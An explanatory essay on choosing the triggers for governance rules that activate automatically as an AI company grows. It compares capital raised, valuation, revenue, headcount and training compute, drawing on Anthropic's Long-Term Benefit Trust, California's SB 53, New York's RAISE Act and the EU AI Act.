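# Choosing the trigger for governance that activates automatically as an AI company grows

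## How a self-activating governance rule works

A springing provision is a legal clause that takes effect only when a stated condition is met, without a new agreement. A familiar example is a power of attorney, a document in which one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to manage their money and property. Under the Utah Legislature's *When power of attorney is effective* (2024), the document takes effect when the principal signs it, unless it names a future date or event. Some principals name their own incapacity, so the agent gains authority only once a doctor certifies in writing that the principal can no longer manage their money and property.

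Some governance rules for artificial intelligence (AI) companies take effect only when the company reaches a set size or its models reach a set level of ability. They then transfer control of the board, end a founder's special powers or bring in stricter oversight. Whoever drafts such a rule has to choose what will activate it. The options include capital raised, valuation, revenue, headcount, computing power, research spending, tests of what the models can do, dates and named events.

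A rule that does not take effect immediately needs a reason to wait. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model text for US states to adopt, has powers of attorney take effect immediately by default, on the reasoning that an agent who can be trusted later can be trusted now. In a 2002 survey that its drafters cite, 61% of lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23% said they preferred "springing" powers, which take effect at a later date or event, though 89% wanted the law to permit springing powers. For companies, the usual reason to wait is cost, because a duty that a large firm can afford may put a small one out of business. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study of how the state might regulate the most capable models, gives the example of US wage law, which excuses businesses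 with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping.

### The parts of a trigger

The *California Report* defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to anyone who exceeds it. A working rule needs more than this, and its drafters have six things to settle.

- The trigger variable is the measured quantity or the event. The *California Report* sorts quantities into four families: facts about the developer (such as headcount), the cost of building a model, facts about the model (such as its score on a test), and the model's impact (such as how many people use it).
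- The threshold is the value at which the rule activates. For US banks that the law treats as systemically important, it is $250 billion in assets.
- The measurement period is the stretch of time that the reading covers. The EU's Digital Services Act counts monthly users, while a US clean-air programme counts tons emitted per year. A company with one freak month could cross a monthly line and stay well under a yearly one.
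- The certifier is the person or body whose finding establishes that the condition has come true. The principal can name one in a power of attorney. Failing that, the uniform act looks to a doctor or psychologist if the principal is impaired, and to a lawyer, judge or official if the principal is missing or in detention.
- The consequence is whatever changes when the rule activates.
- Reversibility is the question of what happens if the variable falls back. An Iowa committee that marked up the uniform act in 2008 proposed that a court's appointment of a conservator (a manager of the principal's property) should normally suspend the agent's power, and that the power should return if the principal recovered. A rule for a company could likewise switch off when the company shrinks, or it could stay on for good.

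Training compute, one of two possible variables specific to AI, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the former US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to the speed of a computer or cluster (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

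A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific thing, such as give real help towards a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a policy that calls for stronger security and deployment controls at set capability thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can evaluate capabilities only once there is a model to test.

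### Who is bound and who benefits

A contingent control transfer shifts votes, or the right to appoint directors, if a stated condition is met. It binds the people who held that power before, usually founders and early shareholders, and benefits whoever receives the power. In a venture-capital contract, the recipients are investors. They can also be outsiders with no financial stake, like the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect a majority of the company's board. The intended beneficiaries are then mostly people outside the company.

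A sunset clause ends a power or a rule on a set date or when a specified event occurs. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a power of attorney ends when its terms provide or once the agent has accomplished the purpose it was granted for. A sunset on a founder's extra votes binds the founder and benefits the other shareholders. But if a company's safety duty expires after five years, the company benefits and the people the duty protected lose that protection.

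Oversight escalation subjects a company to stricter duties, safeguards or outside scrutiny without changing its ownership. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises banks above the $250 billion threshold more closely to protect the financial system, which serves many people besides those banks' own customers. These people never signed an agreement, and they may not be included in the discussions if the company and the regulator later agree to weaken the rule.

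### Why drafters settle for a proxy

A number such as revenue is a proxy for the real worry, which is that a company may have become too powerful for its founders alone to run, or that a model may have become dangerous. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) is the standard source for why people write the proxy into the contract.

Their model has a founder with an idea but no money, and an investor who can fund it. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also cares about private benefits, such as reputation and the satisfaction of running the project. Later, they may disagree about a decision that has to be made, such as whether to close the project down. Bolton (2014) explains in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* that the contract cannot specify the right decision for every future situation,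 because the parties cannot describe some actions and situations in advance, or could not prove them afterwards. The contract therefore has to specify who will decide.

Who should decide depends on how things turn out, which economists call the state of the world. Both parties will see the state, including, for example, whether the project is any good. But they could not prove it to a court, so a clause that gave the investor control "if the project is bad" would be unenforceable. Vauhkonen (2003) explains in *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* that third parties can verify short-term profits, which are likely to correlate with the project's quality. The parties therefore tie control to profits. Goldstein adds in *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that the result can come very close to the ideal if the correlation is high.

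The clause is needed even if the parties can bargain later. A founder with no money cannot pay an investor to give way, though an investor can pay a founder, so it matters who holds control at the start.

### A worked example

Hart (2001) illustrates the argument with an example in *Financial Contracting*. Continuing a project gives its founder private benefits worth $100. In one state of the world, closing the project would save $200, so it should close. The investor would close it, but a founder with a 10% share of the returns would carry on, because closing would bring the founder only $20 and lose the $100. In the other state, closing would save only $80, so the project should continue. The founder would continue it, but the investor, who puts no weight on private benefits, would close it. The investor should therefore have control in the first state and the founder in the second.

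Now take 100 such companies, 50 in each state, and a contract that gives the investor control whenever a verifiable signal points to the first state. If the founder wrongly keeps control, $100 of value goes to waste (the $200 that closing would have saved, less the founder's $100). If the investor wrongly takes control, the waste is $20. Leaving later bargaining aside, as Hart does, the totals are these:

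| How often the signal is right | Founder wrongly keeps control | Investor wrongly takes control | Companies in the wrong hands | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 15 | 30 | $1,800 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 10 | $600 |
| 98% | 1 | 1 | 2 | $120 |

The better-correlated signal leaves control in the wrong hands less often. But a weak signal can be worse than no trigger. If the investor controlled all 100 companies from the start, 50 would be in the wrong hands at a cost of $20 each, for a total of $1,000, compared with the $1,800 lost with the 70% signal. On these numbers, a trigger beats permanent investor control only if its signal is right more than five times in six.

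*An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002) showed that Aghion and Bolton's main finding about contingent control needs an extra condition, because their analysis had overlooked some contracts under which permanent investor control also works. Bolton concedes that the model is still too abstract to be of much practical use, partly because "private benefits" is a vague notion. The theory gives a good reason to use a proxy, but a drafter cannot use it to determine which proxy tracks the thing that matters.

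A correlation also may not last. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of pre-training compute, the computation used in the first stage of training a language model. Early rules used it to identify frontier systems. Since then, reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, and the computation a model uses while running have become relatively more important.

### Triggers that punish success

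Venture-capital contracts already use contingent control. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 investments by fourteen venture-capital partnerships in 119 companies. Some contracts gave the investors voting or board control if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. Some gave the founder a larger share of the returns if the company won a patent or a regulator approved its product. When a company did very well, the investors kept their financial share but gave up most of their control. According to Vauhkonen, neither founders nor investors had full voting control in more than a fifth of the financings. Vauhkonen's own model also includes a middle range in which the two share control.

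In these contracts, founders lose control when the company does badly. Yerramilli (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that where control is contingent, managers should keep it only after good performance. Under a growth trigger, by contrast, an AI company's founders lose control or freedom because the company has succeeded. Hart considers the possibility that a start-up may outgrow its founder, in which case the investor ought to take over in good times, but Kaplan and Strömberg did not find this in their data. Hart tentatively suggests that this is because founders have little reason to work for success if their reward is to lose their jobs. If he is right, venture capital offers no ready precedent for a growth trigger, and drafters should expect the people it binds to respond to it.

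One response is gaming, which means changing real conduct or corporate structure to stay on the preferred side of a threshold. For example, a developer could fine-tune a smaller existing model instead of training a large new one. *Beyond Training* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2026) lists this as one of four techniques for reaching frontier capability below a compute threshold.

Manipulation means changing the reported figure without changing what it measures. For example, a developer could under-report its training compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to check the figure.

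Lag is the time between the development a rule is meant to catch and the moment the rule takes effect. It can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. According to WillMaker's *When Your Power of Attorney Takes Effect*, getting the doctor's certificate for a springing power of attorney could alone take days or weeks, and the principal's finances may suffer in the meantime.

### False alarms and misses

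A trigger can fire when it should not (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it should (a miss). A fixed compute threshold can produce both errors as it ages. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to figures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold that once caught only the leading models will eventually catch models that pose no special danger. Meanwhile, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns, better algorithms reduce the compute that a highly capable model needs, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold.

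Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, drafters need a variable that tracks the underlying state more closely.

Even a good variable will produce many false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that 10 companies in 100 have reached the point where outsiders should take control, and that the signal is right 90% of the time, both for those 10 and for the other 90. The rule activates correctly at nine of the 10, but it also activates at nine of the other 90, so half of its activations are mistakes. If the consequence is extra reporting, nine companies do unnecessary paperwork until someone notices the mistake. If founders lose control of the board, nine who were running their companies well have lost control of them, perhaps permanently.

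## The case for company size: capital, valuation, revenue and headcount

Every company already tracks how much it has raised, how much it has earned and whom it employs, because it needs this information to issue shares, pay tax and run payroll. Investors, auditors and tax authorities then check the figures for their own purposes. A rule that activates at a certain company size can use these existing figures, whereas a rule based on what a model can do requires someone to build a test first.

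Regulators have long experience with size thresholds. US securities law gives newly listed "emerging growth companies" lighter disclosure duties, and a company loses that status once its annual gross revenue reaches $1.235 billion. Anthropic left the box for emerging growth companies unchecked on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its planned public sale of shares. Its revenue was far above the threshold, at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

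Size is also a reasonable proxy for influence. A company with more money can buy more computing power, hire more researchers and reach more people. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, one reason it gave for phasing in the Trust's power was its hypothesis that a young company works best with simple governance, and that checks and balances matter more as the company's effects on outsiders grow. Size is a weaker proxy for danger, because a rich company can have a harmless model.

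### Money as a trigger in venture capital

Kaplan and Strömberg's study of venture-capital contracts, *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), is the best evidence that parties will let measures of company size decide who has control. They recorded financial rights, votes and board seats separately, because a contract can give each of them to a different party. Investors held a majority of board seats in about 25% of the financings and founders in about 14%. In the other 61% neither side had a majority, so a change of one or two seats could decide who controlled the company.

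Venture capitalists usually hold convertible preferred stock, which carries special rights. One almost universal term tied these rights to performance. If the company went public in an offering that raised enough money at a high enough share price, the stock automatically converted to common stock and the special rights ended.

Ordinary contracts therefore already shift control based on capital raised and share price, and they do so when a company succeeds. The investors who lose power under these contracts can sell their shares at a profit soon afterwards, but a founder who loses control of the board has no such built-in compensation.

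### Capital raised: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The total capital a company has raised has two advantages as a trigger. It never falls, so the rule still applies after a bad year. It also tends to rise before the company spends the money, so the rule can take effect first. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

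Anthropic used this variable to decide when outsiders would gain the right to choose most of its board. In 2021 it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large funding round. It reworked the plan over the next two years, and when its Series C round closed in May 2023, it created a special class of shares, Class T, for the Long-Term Benefit Trust alone. The shares have almost no financial value, but they let the trustees elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explains that the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

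The charter called the last step the "Final Phase-In Date". It was the earlier of two dates:

- the close of business on 24 May 2027
- eight months after the date on which the board "determines" that the company has achieved $6 billion in "Total Funds Raised".

The fixed date is a backstop. It falls four years after the Series C round, which fits Anthropic's public promise that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. If Anthropic had grown slowly or found a way to stay under $6 billion, that would have delayed the Trust's majority only until 2027.

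The eight-month delay gives the trustees time to look for directors and investors time to prepare for a different board. But a company can grow a lot in that time. By November 2024, when the delay ended, Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion, more than twice the threshold.

The countdown begins when the board formally finds that the condition has been met. Someone has to decide whether "funds raised" includes money an investor has promised but not yet paid, and a formal finding settles the question on a definite day. But it also means the board certifies the condition that will end its existing members' control. A board that wanted to wait could have delayed the finding, though not beyond the fixed date.

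In 2023 the threshold was about five times what Anthropic had raised, and the company passed it within a year. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a mid-2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch whose author had obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, gives the final phase-in date as November 2024. Counting back eight months puts the board's finding in March 2024, when Amazon paid the last $2.75 billion of a $4 billion investment. The money trigger therefore gave the Trust its right to a majority two and a half years before the fixed date would have.

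| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic creates the Class T shares |
| March 2024 | The board finds that the company has raised $6 billion (inferred from the November date) |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the Trust's first director, Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | The Trust gains the right to elect two of five directors |
| November 2024 | The Trust gains the right to elect three of five |
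| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins the board as a Trust appointee |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board |
| April 2026 | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, giving it four of seven directors |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns |

A springing provision can transfer a right on time without anyone exercising it, and the Trust was slow to use its power. It had planned to elect its first director in 2023 but did so in 2024. It then took about 17 months to use its right to elect a majority of the board, and that majority lasted less than seven weeks. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in October 2026, Kreps's seat was still empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, generally breaks ties.

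### Can shareholders take the power back?

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend its terms. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can amend the terms without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows over time.

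The charter that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes shows how large it had to be. Stockholders could use either of two routes, neither of which counted the votes attached to the Trust's own shares.

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
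| Or, instead of all three: total voting power | 75% | 85% |

An amendment to the Trust's rights in the charter also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five. While the Trust could elect only one director, the other four could have met this condition on their own. Once it had elected three, the other two would have needed the votes of two Trust appointees. This protection was therefore weakest in the first year or so of the phase-in, when the people losing control had the most reason to stop it, and grew stronger as the Trust elected more directors.

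Critics doubted that this was enough. An earlier AI Lab Watch post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that stockholders might be able to override the trustees easily, under terms that nobody outside could read. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes the charter as mildly reassuring but the stockholder thresholds as fairly low until November 2025. After that, the thresholds' strength depended on who held which shares, which was not public. The Trust's agreement was secret too. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that Anthropic had still not disclosed the Trust's terms.

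Morley and colleagues wrote that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could "enforce" the Trust. Critics were concerned that this would let investors control it, but there is a fairly good answer. The Trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules, so Delaware law allows its founding document to name someone else who can. On that reading, the power to enforce matters only if the trustees break the rules.

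In the September 2026 charter, loops found no provision that would let other shareholders overrule the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic published that agreement later in October, among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement that Rijo (2026) catalogued in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. After reading the main filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

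According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a narrower check applies to one of the Trust's four directors, the "designated" director. If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote.

This seat gives the Trust its majority, since without it the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The employees who would vote may care a great deal about safety, but unlike the trustees, they work for the company's managers and usually own its shares.

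The trustees are also not fully independent. They choose their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The Trust has put four people on the board, so the claim that it is powerless goes too far. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust's share has no expiry date, while the founders' new share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, ends if too few founders remain. But nobody outside the company has yet seen the Trust's directors outvote management on an important issue. The case is more encouraging as a test of the trigger variable, because capital raised was easy to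 count and the threshold activated the rule early.

### Valuation: the OpenAI Foundation's warrant

A company's valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, so it can rise long before revenue does. A revenue threshold would have missed Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, because it had no product to sell when it reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025.

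OpenAI tied a transfer of wealth to its share price when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. Under the announced terms, the Foundation will get "significant" additional equity if the share price has increased more than tenfold after 15 years. The announcement did not include the number of shares.

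A tenfold rise over 15 years is growth of about 16.6% a year. The reorganisation valued the company at roughly $500 billion, so if the number of shares stayed constant, it would have to be worth about $5 trillion for its share price to rise tenfold.

A trigger based on share price responds only if the existing owners have become richer, whereas one based on total valuation also responds when the company raises money. Suppose a company worth $500 billion sells $100 billion of new shares at the current price. Its valuation rises to $600 billion, a fifth of the way to doubling, but each share is worth what it was before.

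This may make the people who pay for the transfer less inclined to fight it. If the warrant were worth 5% of the company, the other shareholders' stake would be worth about nine and a half times its original value instead of ten. That is a much smaller loss than a founder losing the board at $6 billion, so Hart's worry that people will not work for a success that removes them from their position applies much less here.

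But the warrant does not shift control, because the Foundation already has the right to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. The warrant is a precedent for sharing wealth at a set valuation, so the case for moving board seats at a set valuation needs other evidence.

A public company's share price is visible every day but volatile. Drafters can reduce the effect of short-term swings by averaging the price over a set period. Tesla's 2018 pay award for Elon Musk released shares as the company reached a series of market values, and its average value had to meet each one over both six months and 30 days, so a brief spike would not count. A private company gets a new price only when someone buys its shares, and that price can be far from what the company is worth.

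### Revenue: California and New York

Revenue measures what customers pay for a company's products, so it is a closer guide than valuation to the company's present influence and its ability to bear the cost of a rule. Large companies also rely on it in their own contracts. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, although the figures are blacked out in the published agreement.

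California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

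All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and give their staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

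The full duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue conditions, so each condition excludes companies that the other alone would wrongly include. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and no frontier model has no duties under the law. A university spin-off that trains a frontier model on donated computers has the basic duties but does not need to pay for a full compliance department.

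The affiliates rule closes the most obvious gap by counting the whole group's revenue when a conglomerate puts its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A minority investor's revenue does not count, however much computing power that investor supplies.

New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same test as California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. As in California, the test includes affiliates and applies together with the 10²⁶ compute condition. The amended law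 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California and New York now use the same $500 million revenue threshold, which spares companies from keeping two sets of calculations. New York largely copied California, so the match does not show that $500 million is the right number. The figure hardly matters for the current leaders, since Anthropic takes in that much in under three days at its third-quarter rate.

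The revenue threshold matters much more for a laboratory that is still growing, and the test is slow to cover such a company. Dario Amodei has put Anthropic's revenue for 2023 at about $100 million. By March 2024, the company had raised the $6 billion that started the Trust's timetable, but its revenue for the previous year would have been about a fifth of California's threshold. The threshold is also fixed in dollars, though SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

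The federal government may displace both laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the revenue tests stand unless Congress overrides or a court blocks them.

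### Profit: the Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a much higher financial trigger. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. It would sign while such profits were still unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time and might earn it goodwill.

The proposal measures profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, so the threshold stays up to date without amendment. The share of profit that the company gives away rises in steps, like an income tax. In an illustrative schedule, the company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on the part above 10%.

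If world output is $100 trillion and a company makes an annual profit of $1.5 trillion, the first $100 billion is exempt. The company gives 1% of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion, and 20% of the remaining $500 billion, which is $100 billion. The total is $109 billion, or about 7% of its profit. Because each rate applies only to profit above its threshold, an extra dollar of profit never costs the company more than 50 cents. A control transfer can't be graduated this way, because a board majority changes hands all at once.

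Profit suits a promise to share wealth, because it measures what the company can afford to give, but it is a poor measure of power. A company that spends everything it earns on computing power and research may report no profit while it becomes dominant. Accounting rules can also make a booming company look like a failing one under a profit trigger. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion because its rising share price made the notes it had issued to investors more expensive on paper. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

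### Headcount: a precedent from labour law

Employment law often uses headcount thresholds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against discrimination at work, applies to employers with at least 15 employees. Another federal law requires most employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Courts have settled many questions about how to count employees. In *Walters v. Metropolitan Educational Enterprises* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that everyone on the payroll counts, including part-time workers on their days off.

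In Germany, once a company has more than 500 employees, they generally elect a third of its supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Above 2,000 employees, they elect half, although the shareholders can choose the chair, who has a casting vote. These changes do not depend on the founders' consent or the company's profits. This is the closest existing size-based rule to the one an AI company would need, because it moves board seats from owners to people who need not own shares as the company grows.

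One argument for using headcount as the trigger is that an AI company can't easily hide its employees. They appear in payroll and tax records, and each of them could confirm that they work there. Founders also can't supervise everything in person once the staff is large, which is one reason to want more formal checks.

No major rule for frontier AI developers uses headcount as its trigger, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The phase-in of Anthropic's Trust didn't use it either. AI laws that count staff mostly do so to excuse small firms. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, exempted some businesses with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from certain duties when they used high-risk systems. The EU's AI Act makes some concessions to small and medium-sized companies, which EU policy defines partly by their having fewer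 than 250 staff.

Germany's threshold suits its purpose because it counts the employees it is meant to protect. A frontier AI developer mainly puts people outside the company at risk, and how many are at risk has little to do with the size of its staff. The link may weaken further as AI systems do more of the work, since a company could then become more powerful while its headcount stayed the same or fell.

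## The case for compute and research spending

A company that replaces its staff with AI systems still needs chips to train and run them. Its chip use and research budget can therefore show how much effort it is putting into building more capable models, even if its headcount stays flat. Both can also pass the trigger's threshold before the company has sold anything.

### Training compute as a first filter

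*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best variable for deciding which general-purpose AI models regulators should examine first, mainly because it tracks capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute increases. Fewer errors usually go with better performance on practical tasks. A developer that cuts compute without improving its methods should therefore end up with a weaker model.

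Their other reasons are practical. Training compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate in advance, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. A cloud company renting out the chips can confirm how much its customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A high threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, on optimistic assumptions and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

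Compute is related to danger only indirectly. More compute tends to go with fewer errors, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. If each of these correlations were 0.9, and each factor affected risk only through the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

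Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to trigger scrutiny, and safeguards to depend on the results of tests and risk assessments. Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, could begin at the threshold if the developer can drop them when they prove unnecessary. In general, Heim and Koessler hold that a crude proxy should have provisional consequences that impose little burden. This supports using training compute to increase oversight, but counts against using it alone to transfer control of a board, because founders may never regain that control.

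### The arithmetic

For many language models, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments the model learns from). For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or about six in total.

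A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order and in California's and New York's laws.

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer can instead estimate compute from the hardware, whatever the model's design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C = N × L × H × U, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 chips running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each would take about 65 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor with both the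 model's design and the chip records can check one estimate against the other.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

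The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission sets out how the presumption works in practice:

1. The provider estimates the model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider keeps monitoring the total throughout the model's life.
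2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate.
3. It can argue in the notice that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, which can include actual or forecast test scores.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The extra duties apply while it decides, and they end only if it accepts.

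A provider can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because someone still has to maintain a dangerous model's safeguards, however good they are. After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

The rebuttal procedure partly corrects for the threshold's age. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, and that standard rises as AI improves. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2024 but far behind a few years later. Its provider would still have to notify the Commission, but would have a better chance of getting the duties lifted. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

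The Commission can designate a model as part of the class even if it falls below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to report that a model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model, treat the duties as having applied since the crossing, and fine the provider.

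A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become a provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the modifier can't find out its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

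These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

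The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties for general-purpose models were already in force, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the amendment did not roll back any rules in force.

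By late November 2026 the EU's AI Office had taken its first enforcement actions (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), but its ability to check compute figures was less advanced. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Outsiders can check training compute in principle, as Heim and Koessler argue, but the main law that relies on it still depends largely on what companies report.

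### Triggering on what the company spends

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample statute applies to any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research is work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data. Its express or foreseeable aim must be a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason roughly as well as a typical person, or better.

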